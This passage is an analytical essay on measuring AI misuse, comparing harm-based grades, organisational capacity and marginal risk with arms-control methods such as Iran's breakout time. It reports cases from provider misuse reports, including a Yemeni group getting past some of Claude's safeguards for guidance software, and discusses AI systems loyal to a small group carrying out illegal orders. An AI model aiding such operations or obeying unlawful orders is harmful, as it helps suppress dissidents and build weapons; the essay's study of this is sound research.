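The scale of a standing programme depends on how many offices it has and how many targets, platforms and countries it can handle at once. Investigators can look for accounts and websites reused across campaigns, regular reports to superiors, and preparations for future work. The Chinese operators claimed to have created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents in case the dissidents moved there. An organisation planning a single campaign would have little reason to do that.

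Smeets explains why such programmes survive exposure by dividing a cyber force's infrastructure into two kinds. After a failure, attackers generally have to abandon control infrastructure, such as the website addresses and email accounts used to run an operation. They rarely throw away preparatory infrastructure, which includes databases of possible targets and facilities for training and testing. Much the same probably applies to influence operations. A social media company can delete fake accounts, but the operators keep their lists of dissidents and their knowledge of what the company failed to notice.

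A programme that exists mainly on paper would not count. Smeets says that over 40 states have publicly established some kind of military cyber command. Nakayama (2023), whose review *No shortcuts* shares its title with Smeets's book, says that only a few of the states that claim such forces actively conduct cyber operations, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. American University's *No Shortcuts*, another review of the book, notes that an organisation can pool resources and knowledge but can also blur the line between military work and espionage, which increases the risk of exposure.

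OpenAI's February report also describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network of social media channels, who had the model edit proposals for covert interference in African politics. The plans included a network of local agents and large public events, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals. They are good evidence that Rybar was looking for clients, but not that it had teams in Africa.

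The three parts of the measure can be applied to three of the operations in OpenAI's report:

| | Chinese "cyber special operations" | Rybar network | "No Bell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | 300 operators in one province, by the user's account | Several ChatGPT users, total unknown | At least a writer and a manager |
| Routine | Periodic reports and over 100 tactics | Batches of comments for many X and Telegram accounts | Managers' feedback on drafts |
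| Standing programme | A website known since 2024 and an X account active in both January and November 2025 | Established channels, but only proposals for African teams | References to earlier Facebook Pages, since removed |
| Breakout Scale | No grade | Top of Category Three | Low end of Category Four |

"No Bell" has the highest Breakout grade because African news websites published its articles, although it shows the fewest signs of capacity. The Chinese programme would rank first on capacity, but mainly because of a staffing figure that OpenAI could not confirm.

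### Why harm may be a late warning

The main argument for Baker's proposal depends on the difference between a stock and a flow. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, like the water in a bath. A flow is an amount per unit of time, like the water coming out of the tap. Capacity is a stock, since an office has a certain number of trained people on any given day. Harm is a flow, since people suffer it over weeks or years as the office does its work. The argument, with its unstated assumptions filled in, runs as follows:

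1. An organisation does harm over time by using its capacity. This is a matter of definition.
2. The capacity outlives any one campaign. This is an empirical claim.
3. Harm appears some time after the organisation has built the capacity, and much of it happens out of sight. These are empirical claims.
4. Investigators can find evidence of the capacity before they find evidence of the harm. This is an empirical claim.
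5. Organisations with more capacity tend to do more harm later. This is an empirical claim.
6. A grade based on harm therefore warns too late, at a point when a grade based on capacity could already have given warning.

A rough formula shows what a harm-based grade can miss:

harm in a month = capacity × share of capacity in use × harm per unit of work

A low figure for harm may mean that the organisation is weak, or that a strong organisation was idle that month or busy but bad at its job. Its managers could change how much of its capacity is in use with a single order, but building that capacity may have taken years.

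In the Chinese case, there is fairly good evidence that organisational capacity lasts beyond a single campaign. Besides the reused account and website, investigators found a smear campaign that the ChatGPT user also described in their reports. It linked three dissidents to a sex scandal, apparently began in mid-2023, and spread across blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr and other sites.

But organisations also lose capacity. Nelson and Winter point out that a person who uses a skill briefly every year or two cannot perform it as reliably as someone who uses it five days a week. Drills help, but they cost money and are a poor substitute for real work. Levitt and March add that organisations lose knowledge when they take on many new people at once or have weak control over distant offices. Investigators should therefore date any estimate of capacity, and lower the estimate if the organisation has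 been inactive.

Whether harm comes late depends on the kind of misuse. S2T's surveillance platform was at the pilot stage when Anthropic found it, so there was time for a warning. But a fraudster can take a victim's money on the first day, and then the harm may be the earliest sign of misuse.

The Chinese user's reports also describe harm that outsiders would struggle to see. Operators allegedly used over 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan X user and sent them terrorist images in direct messages. Plain-clothes officers allegedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if they were authentic. Counting views and shares would not have revealed the messages or the officers' involvement. However, OpenAI could not confirm these reports, so they show that harm can be hidden but not how much there was.

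The claim that investigators can see capacity early is more doubtful, because capacity gives an earlier warning only when somebody can see inside the organisation. If the Chinese official had edited the reports with a model running on a police computer, the first visible sign might well have been the harassment.

The Takaichi campaign does little to support the idea that more capacity leads to more harm. Its videos drew single-digit views, even though hundreds of operators may have been available. The argument is more plausible for harassment, where an additional operator can threaten an additional person without needing an audience.

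### An illustration with 300 operators

Baker, in her newsletter for OpenAI, singled out AI tools for monitoring, translation and content generation. A simple calculation illustrates how such tools could add capacity, and where the limits are. The number of operators comes from the ChatGPT user's claim about one province, and the other figures are invented.

Suppose a unit of 300 people spends 40 per cent of its hours on monitoring, translation and writing reports. AI cuts the time needed for those tasks by three quarters, even after counting the time staff spend checking its work. The tasks now take 10 per cent of the unit's original hours and everything else still takes 60 per cent, so the unit can do all its old work in 70 per cent of the time.

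If it fills the spare time with more of the same mix of work, its output per hour rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 43 per cent. It then produces as much as about 429 people would without AI, a gain of about 129 staff-equivalents. The time saved equals the hours of only 90 people, but those 90 also work faster with AI, so they add as much as about 129 people would without it.

For a unit of N people, let p be the share of hours spent on tasks that AI can help with, and r the share of that time AI saves. The gain in staff-equivalents is then

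N × pr / (1 − pr)

The result depends heavily on p and r, as these variations for a unit of 300 show:

| Share of hours on tasks AI can help with | Time saved on those tasks | Rise in output per hour | Staff-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 18% | 53 |
| 40% | 25% | 11% | 33 |
| 40% | 75% | 43% | 129 |
| 40% | 100% | 67% | 200 |
| 80% | 75% | 150% | 450 |

Even if AI did the monitoring, translation and reports instantly, a unit that spends 40 per cent of its hours on them could not increase its output by more than 67 per cent, because the rest of its work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. In a police unit, the remaining work might include interrogating suspects or visiting their landlords, which a language model cannot do.

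The calculation also assumes that the unit has more useful work to do and that its people can switch between jobs. If the translators cannot do anything else, the unit might put all its spare time into monitoring, translation and reports. It would then produce four times as much of these but no more of anything else, and dissidents might notice no difference.

An investigator would seldom know how an organisation divides its hours, so a single figure for staff-equivalents would usually be falsely precise, and a range would be better. The formula still helps investigators decide what to look for, because evidence about how staff spend their days can matter more than evidence about which model they use.

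### Staff who cannot refuse

Measuring AI in staff-equivalents treats it as interchangeable with people who do the same work. But a leader planning something that staff might oppose could have reason to prefer AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could replace these people, and would not refuse orders, leak documents or defect.

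People's refusal to cooperate has mattered in the past. Davidson and colleagues' examples include soldiers who would not help with coups, corporate whistleblowers, and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategic planning. In April 2025, they described such AI as far beyond existing systems. They also don't expect AI to be blindly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow laws and ethical norms as well as its leaders' instructions. They worry about cases where those instructions conflict with the law or ethical norms. In one of their scenarios, a military trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes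 first, and the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

Harassing dissidents takes much less capability than staging a coup. An office that profiles critics mainly needs software that can read, translate and write. Each analyst the software replaces is one fewer person who might object or talk to a journalist.

The Chinese case shows that this depends on who controls the model. An official who relies on a foreign company's chatbot is using a tool that can refuse requests, as ChatGPT did over Takaichi, and the company can read what the official sends. Investigators should therefore record how many people still have to cooperate and who controls the model, alongside any estimate of staff-equivalents.

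AI could also remove some of the everyday friction in organisations. Nelson and Winter describe routine work as a truce between people with different interests. Employees do the usual amount of work under the usual supervision, and managers tolerate some lateness, rule-breaking and even sabotage. If a manager suddenly demands more, the conflict may reopen. Software has no such interests to defend, so managers could give it new tasks without renegotiating.

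However, an organisation that replaces too many people could lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. Levitt and March warn that automated systems for retrieving routines struggle to reproduce the informal checks of older methods, and leave less room for the accidental experiments through which organisations learn. An office run mostly by AI might do familiar work efficiently but be poor at noticing when its methods had stopped working.

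### Large organisations may adopt AI slowly

One objection to the calculation is that it assumes all 300 operators use AI well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a state or group adopting a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power* sets out this view, known as adoption-capacity theory. A Chinese police force can use open-weight models, so money is unlikely to be its main obstacle, but reorganising its offices could be much harder than paying for the technology.

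Researchers disagree about how to measure this kind of flexibility. In his work on terrorist groups and suicide bombing, Horowitz used a group's age, on the theory that older organisations are more rigid. His critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum on international security, argue that size is a better indicator. China's police are both old and large, so they would probably be slow to change by either measure. Their size gives them a lot of capacity, but it may also make it harder for them to add more with AI.

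Nelson and Winter's truce helps explain the delay. An improvement that looks easy to an outsider may threaten somebody's position, and colleagues may resist even a harmless change in case it is a test of their resolve. Levitt and March describe another obstacle, the competency trap. People who are good at an inferior method get better results from it than from a superior method they have hardly tried, so they keep using it and never gain enough experience with the better one.

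If only half of the 300 operators adopted the tools, the gain in the main example would be about 64 staff-equivalents instead of 129. According to the ChatGPT user's monthly report, teams had "experimented" with the Chinese models, which would fit an even earlier stage of adoption.

The case for measuring capacity holds even when adoption is slow, but investigators should look for evidence of regular use, not just access. Slow adoption may also be temporary. Levitt and March observe that old routines are unlikely to last when the new ones are much better. And some uses of AI cause little disruption. An official can have a chatbot polish a report without reorganising the office, although the gain is correspondingly small.

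Small groups have fewer habits and interests to overcome. Anthropic says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hacking operations and individual operators. A person who uses AI to do the work of ten adds only nine staff-equivalents, far fewer than the police unit would gain even if only half its operators used AI. But that person may now be able to run an operation that used to require a team, and an investigator who followed Baker in looking for provincial offices and hundreds of operators could miss it.

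## How intelligence analysts and arms controllers assess capability

Governments had to judge what secretive organisations could do long before AI companies did. Military analysts count an adversary's forces and compare them with their own side's. Arms controllers also need a unit that both sides accept, such as the amount of uranium in one bomb, so that they can express a danger as the number of months a country would need to produce that amount. Baker's idea of organisational capacity resembles both methods, and AI investigators have begun to borrow from them.

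### Capability and intent

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer wrote down a formula for the way governments perceive threats:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, a government that sees no intent, or no capability, sees no threat. Britain's nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but Americans do not worry about them. Neither capability nor intent has a unit, so nobody can calculate a threat this way. The formula is mainly a reminder to estimate each separately.

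Analysts often give more weight to capability than to intent. A navy takes decades to build, and satellites can photograph the shipyards throughout, whereas a leader can change their mind overnight and tell nobody. Defence ministries also order equipment years ahead, so they plan against what a neighbour could do by the time the equipment arrives.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compared British assessments of Nazi Germany with American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She found that intelligence agencies tended to infer an adversary's intentions from its weapons, partly because they had the staff and expertise to track weapons. Political leaders relied more on their own theories and on their impressions of the other side's leaders. An agency that infers intent from capability doesn't have separate estimates of the two, so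 multiplying them to assess a threat in effect counts the same weapons twice.

An AI provider often has the opposite problem, because users explain what they want. OpenAI knew from the Chinese official's own reports that the operation aimed to silence critics, but could not confirm how many people worked on it. Stated intentions are a biased guide, though. Anthropic warns that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since more skilled ones can make their requests look harmless. Ranking cases by what users admit to would therefore tend to put the least skilled users first. Some people may also not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

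### Counting forces and comparing them

The simplest way to estimate military capability is to draw up an order of battle, a list of an adversary's units with their commanders, strength, equipment and location. Analysts assemble it from photographs, intercepted messages, captured documents and interviews with prisoners and defectors. They can often fill the gaps because armies are standardised, so an unseen battalion probably has about as many soldiers as those already counted.

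Baker's description of the Chinese programme's province-level teams and hundreds of operators resembles the start of an order of battle. But nobody outside China knows whether the provinces have teams of a standard size, so OpenAI was right not to estimate the national total from one province.

Net assessment goes further by estimating how an adversary's forces would fare against a particular opponent. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, had his staff compare both sides' training, doctrine, logistics and long-term trends as well as their numbers of weapons. In an influence operation, the opponents include the social media companies that remove fake accounts. The campaign against Takaichi quickly lost many accounts this way, and a count of operators alone would leave out those losses.

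A net assessment is usually a long written judgement, and two competent analysts may disagree about it. Countries negotiating a treaty need something narrower that they can limit.

### The significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It measures this material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs.

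These figures are conventions. States that already have nuclear weapons have built warheads with less material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). But inspectors use the same figures in every country, so they can set goals that others can check, such as being able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity from a plant since the last accounting.

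They also need to know how quickly they must notice a diversion. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of material, meaning how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal parts for a bomb. Detection time should roughly match conversion time, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. The current conversion times and the goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary are:

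| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in other unused forms | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, a state could finish the parts about three weeks before the inspectors were due to notice. The two numbers match only approximately, but the agency has published both, so anyone can see the gap and object to it.

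The IAEA bases its conversion times on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes, and has built the other components of the weapon. When its analysts work out how a particular state might acquire material for a bomb, they assess capability alone, considering which routes are technically plausible without judging whether the state intends to take them.

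### Working out Iran's breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It became the main measure for the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. When the talks began, Iran's breakout time was weeks, and American negotiators had instructions to extend it to a year for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The deal therefore limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), all of the oldest type, and a stockpile of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

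The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group, published its arithmetic in *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. Enrichment has its own measure of effort, the separative work unit (SWU), and the calculation has three steps:

1. Iran's production records suggested that each centrifuge did about 0.79 SWU a year.
2. At that rate, 5,060 centrifuges would do about 4,000 SWU a year.
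3. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 4,000 SWU, so Iran would need 12 months.

As a formula:

breakout time in months = 12 × work needed for one bomb / (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

The stockpile matters because part of the enrichment work is already done. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes two physicists who call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". If Iran started with enough for one bomb, which the Wisconsin Project put at 1,053 kilograms, only about 955 SWU would remain, and the same 5,060 centrifuges could finish in 2.9 months. In the autumn of 2015, before the limits took effect, Iran had about 8,300 kilograms ready for further enrichment and around 9,000 working centrifuges, which gave a breakout time of 1.6 months.

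The 300 kilograms that Iran could keep was less than a third of what one bomb required. The 12-month estimate excludes this material. Including it would, by simple proportion, shorten the estimate to a little over nine months.

Other inputs move the answer by at least as much. Olli Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, put the work needed for a bomb at 5,000 SWU and the output of each centrifuge at between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. Heinonen had been in charge of the IAEA's inspections, so this was not an outsider's guess. For 5,060 centrifuges and natural uranium, combinations of the two sets of figures give these results:

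| Work needed for one bomb | Yearly output of each centrifuge | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 SWU | 0.79 SWU | 12 months |
| 4,000 SWU | 1 SWU | 9.5 months |
| 5,000 SWU | 1 SWU | 12 months |
| 5,000 SWU | 0.75 SWU | 16 months |

Two of the combinations agree on a year, but only because a higher estimate of the work cancels out a higher estimate of the output. A reader given only the final figure would miss this. Because the analysts published their inputs, a reader can see what they disagree about and which measurement would settle it.

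The common unit also made bargaining possible. Negotiators could allow Iran more uranium in exchange for fewer centrifuges, or the reverse, while keeping breakout time the same. They couldn't make a similar trade between, for example, fake accounts and translators, because nobody knows how many fake accounts are worth one translator.

### What the breakout estimate leaves out

The formula assumes a fixed number of centrifuges, but Iran was going to keep thousands of spares in storage, and critics of the deal thought it could install them quickly. The Brookings Institution's *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* argues that carelessly installed centrifuges break, and that Iran had installed about 5,000 in one year and 6,000 the next. Inspectors would also notice work on that scale. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's critique, however, points out that North Korea had undone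 similar restrictions faster than expected.

A state also needs time to turn a bomb's worth of uranium into a weapon. The Arms Control Association cites a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that Iran could produce the material in six months but would need about two years to build a weapon. Iran would probably want several bombs, which would take longer, because a state with a single untested bomb would invite an attack it couldn't deter.

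Events after the United States left the deal in 2018 showed that a state's capability can grow substantially without a matching change in its intent. From May 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step, and by June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen from a year to between three and six months. Yet the US State Department judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Iran's leaders apparently wanted relief from sanctions and were shortening the breakout time to put pressure on the other governments. Capability changed while intent stayed the same, though analysts usually treat capability as the slow and steady term in Singer's formula.

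An estimate of this kind can be no more reliable than the inventory it is based on. The IAEA lost its ability to monitor Iran's production of centrifuges in early 2021, so nobody could say whether Iran had since made more than it installed at its declared sites. After the strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project, calculated that a surplus of just 10 per cent over the previous four years would have given Iran more than 1,300 unused advanced machines.

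### Nitze's test

Inspectors cannot catch every treaty breach, so governments have to decide which ones they must be able to detect. During the debate over SALT II, a 1979 agreement to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons, supporters asked for "adequate" verification. According to the CIA's *SALT II*, this meant being able to detect a secret Soviet deployment large enough to be strategically significant, but not necessarily every minor violation.

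Ronald Reagan's administration wanted a stricter standard, called "effective" verification. In *The Verification Issue*, the conservative Heritage Foundation argued that earlier officials had been wrong to dismiss violations as too small to matter, and gave the Soviet SS-25 missile as an example of a serious one. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of Paul Nitze's biography, Nitze reported directly to Secretary of State George Shultz in Reagan's second term. Nitze defined verification as effective if, when the other side exceeds a treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States can detect it in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Later administrations adopted his definition.

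Nitze's test turns a question about equipment into one about time, so Heinonen divided Iran's breakout time into the time needed to detect a violation and the time left to act on it. Inspectors would discover an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran tried to hide the violation, inspectors would need at least two months to analyse samples from its plants and probably another month to confirm the result. If the breakout time were a year, other governments would have up to nine months to respond, less any time lost arguing over the evidence. In autumn 2015, when the breakout time was 1.6 months, Iran could have completed a breakout before the first results came back.

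The same question applies to AI misuse. Anthropic met the first half of Nitze's test when it found S2T's surveillance platform at the pilot stage, but closing the account may not have denied the vendor the benefit. Arms controllers have a similar difficulty. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of the system and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples.

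### What a count of equipment misses

The breakout formula leaves out how many technicians a country has to run its centrifuges, how good they are and how much they have practised. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the time Iran would need to restart its underground enrichment plant depended on all three.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, focuses on tacit knowledge in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied the large Soviet and American programmes, smaller ones in Iraq and South Africa, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Much of what weapons scientists know is unwritten, like the know-how that Nelson and Winter described in firms, and it often belongs to a team rather than any one member. When Soviet planners moved production of one biological weapon to a new site, the staff there needed several years to make it work, despite having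 written instructions and colleagues from the old site. Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and trained scientists but failed to produce an effective biological weapon.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that a programme's organisation could determine whether its scientists learned from one another. Stable teams and open discussion helped them learn, but secrecy made it harder, because dividing the work so that nobody sees the whole also prevents people from solving problems together. Analysts who judge a covert programme by counting its laboratories and scientists are therefore likely to overestimate its capability, and some have done so.

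In 1995, after interviewing American nuclear weapons designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi suggested that a country could partly lose the ability to make such weapons if a generation of designers retired without training successors, even if the documents survived.

This research supports Baker's interest in how an organisation works rather than what it owns. It also makes her measure harder to apply, because satellite images don't show how well people work together. The IAEA avoids this difficulty by assuming that the state already has all the skills it needs. That assumption is sensible for deciding when to raise an alarm, because it gives the shortest time in which the danger could arrive, but it would be a poor way to predict what most organisations will manage to do.

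Tacit knowledge is also hard to take away. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran already had the technical ability to build a bomb, and the Arms Control Association observes that no limit on centrifuges could remove that ability. Closing an AI account likewise cannot undo what its users have learned.

### Anthropic's readiness charts

In September 2026, Anthropic used these methods in a misuse report that described six cases related to conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. For some of them, it plotted the work on charts that engineers use to track projects.

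Two charts show how far a project has come, whether or not it has done any damage. The first is the "systems engineering V". Its left arm runs down from a project's general requirements to its detailed design, and its right arm runs up from assembling and testing the parts to testing the whole system. The second is the scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA developed. Its nine levels run from the observation of a basic scientific principle to a system that has worked in actual use.

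In the Yemeni case, a group in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. According to Anthropic, its members used Claude "in place of human software engineers" to develop guidance software. They ran several copies of the model at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all.

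The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Its chart shows the group's work extending from breaking down the requirements to integration and testing. Anthropic says it could see little of the wider programme and that the chart covers only the use of Claude for guidance software.

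Like S2T's unfinished platform, this project would score close to zero for harm. The chart is more useful because it shows that a group investigating a failed field test is much further along than one still collecting ideas. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that does not depend on Claude, so it kept some of its gains even after Anthropic banned its accounts.

In the larger of the two Russian projects, developers tried to build a swarm of autonomous attack drones, which they called "DronDoc" or "Serafim". They began in mid-May 2026, tested their software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic combined the two kinds of chart in this case to show which stages of development the work had covered and how close it had come to a viable system. It also rated the maturity of each system the developers had tried to build.

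Anthropic believes the developers were a small freelance team and not a state body. They said they had funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state organisations, but Anthropic could not verify this. Of the nine accounts it linked to them, eight had done only ordinary freelance work.

This case shows the main weakness of readiness levels as a measure of organisational capacity. They describe a product, and a handful of freelancers can bring one product to an advanced stage without being able to make it in quantity, train people to use it or develop a different one. A large ministry beginning a project would score lower, although it has far more capacity. Readiness levels are more like breakout time, because they suggest how near a particular danger is.

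The charts are also hard to compare across cases. Anthropic used the cycle by which armed forces select and attack targets to chart a Chinese software project for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. It used the stages of intelligence work to chart another Chinese case, in which a user collected information on foreign microwave weapons. Each framework suits its case, but a reader cannot tell from the charts which case is more serious. For the air-defence project, Anthropic also counted how often the user mentioned particular weapons, and cautioned that the counts show the user's interests, not their achievements.

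Software is only one part of a weapon. Engineers normally rate a system as no more ready than its least developed essential part. An AI provider mostly sees the code, so it could judge a project nearly finished when the hardware barely exists, or not realize that the hardware has been ready for years.

### What carries over to AI misuse

The most useful practice to borrow may be estimating how long something would take. An investigator could estimate how soon an organisation would be working normally again after losing its accounts, a rough counterpart to breakout time. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to American AI models, and the operator was back within days. A group that needed a year to recover would be much less worrying, even if it had done as much work before the ban.

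Investigators could also copy the practice of publishing inputs. For instance, an estimate in staff-equivalents is of little use unless readers can see its assumptions.

Unlike arms controllers, AI companies and governments have not agreed on a unit for measuring capability. Staff-equivalents are not interchangeable the way kilograms of uranium-235 are, because one operator may be worth ten others and translation work is no substitute for detective work. Agreeing on definitions is hard even for physical objects. Ifft reports that START I, the American-Soviet treaty of 1991, contained 124 definitions, and that its negotiators had so much trouble defining a missile that they settled on different definitions for three classes.

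Assessments of AI misuse also lack a declared baseline. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the two governments declared what weapons they had and reported changes, exchanging over 3,000 notifications in about three years. Ifft warns that without an agreed starting count, it could be very difficult to establish later quantities. No police force has declared how many people it employs to harass dissidents. If OpenAI found evidence next year of 600 operators in the same Chinese province, it would not know whether the unit had doubled or the official's figure of 300 had been wrong.

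New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year, and inspectors arrived with a list of what they should find. AI providers have no comparable right to inspect an office that runs open-weight models on its own computers.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful about treaties on AI development, which can require thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could check much as they check nuclear equipment. It argues that governments should start with an incomplete verification system and prepare to close the gaps later. But such treaties would do little about the misuse of existing models, because a provincial police office that has downloaded one doesn't need thousands of chips to translate posts and write reports.

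Without inspections, outsiders mostly learn about hidden programmes by luck. Ifft recalls that a dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production was discovered after a leak killed people living nearby. OpenAI was similarly lucky to learn of the "cyber special operations". Investigators may find one programme this way, but they still don't know how many others have stayed hidden because their staff were more careful.

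## The case for counting only the difference AI makes

On a third view of misuse, investigators can learn nothing about AI from the harm an actor did or the capacity it has unless they also know what the actor would have done without AI. Even if they could count every operator in the Chinese programme, they wouldn't know what AI had added to it. Spamouflage, the older network linked to Chinese law enforcement, was posting videos in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

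Researchers call this difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the AI system − expected harm without it

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) credit Kapoor and colleagues (2024) with the reasoning for counting only the difference AI makes, which is that bad actors are unlikely to choose an AI system unless it gives them some advantage over the other tools they could use. If an ordinary internet search turns up the same dangerous instructions, a chatbot that provides them adds little.

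People can easily overlook this comparison. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with Google. Later studies that made the comparison produced what Goldstein and Sastry call a messier picture.

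### Without AI, or without this model?

The size of the difference depends on whether the comparison is with having no AI or with having the next-best model. Suppose an office could write 100 reports a month by hand, 300 with a free open-weight model, and 320 with the best commercial model. AI as a whole adds 220 reports, but the commercial model adds only 20. Its maker could truthfully say that banning the office from using it would make little difference. Every other company whose model has a close substitute could say the same, although the office would write far fewer reports if none of these models existed.

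The campaign against Takaichi raises this problem. ChatGPT contributed nothing to its planning, but the Chinese models that the operators probably used may have contributed a good deal. A company deciding whether to restrict its own model needs to know what users would switch to. Someone studying how AI is changing a police force needs to compare it with a force that has no AI.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

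Goldstein works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Sastry was at OpenAI when they wrote their paper. They propose judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system for a particular purpose in three stages:

- **Plausibility:** Can the system do the task at all? Testers usually find out by playing the part of an attacker, which is known as red-teaming. One success is enough.
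- **Performance:** How well, cheaply and reliably does the system do the task, and is it better than the alternatives? Researchers estimate marginal risk here.
- **Observed use:** Who actually uses the system this way, for what exactly, and how often?

The MIT exercise showed that misuse was plausible, but not how well it would work. Misuse reports document actual use, which often differs from what testers expected. Goldstein and Sastry imagine testers who worry about chemistry while terrorists use a chatbot for the timing and logistics of an attack. The Chinese official who used ChatGPT mainly as an editor is a real example of such unexpected use. But an investigator can know that an office used a model without knowing whether the model helped.

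The scheme covers only the likelihood of misuse. In its summary, CSET leaves the severity of the harm to other research. Someone could therefore work through all three stages and conclude that police forces are very likely to use AI for their paperwork, without learning how much this matters.

### What the trials found

The most direct way to measure the difference AI makes is a controlled trial in which researchers give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare the results. Researchers published four large trials of this kind in 2026.

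Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work on biology problems at a computer for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had non-experts write plans for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, then had specialists rate the plans. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on hacking that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND.

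| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, in groups of 10 and 47 | Biology problems taking up to 13 hours | 4.16 times more accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
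| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of varying skill | Three simulated cyberattacks | Mostly no statistically significant difference |

The laboratory result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, although it is better evidence against a huge effect. Four of the 77 people with AI finished, and five of the 76 without it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

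Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because a chatbot cannot teach what people learn by watching and doing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went through the participants' transcripts and found that the chatbots also often gave incorrect advice. Models' advice had become more accurate by 2026, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently.

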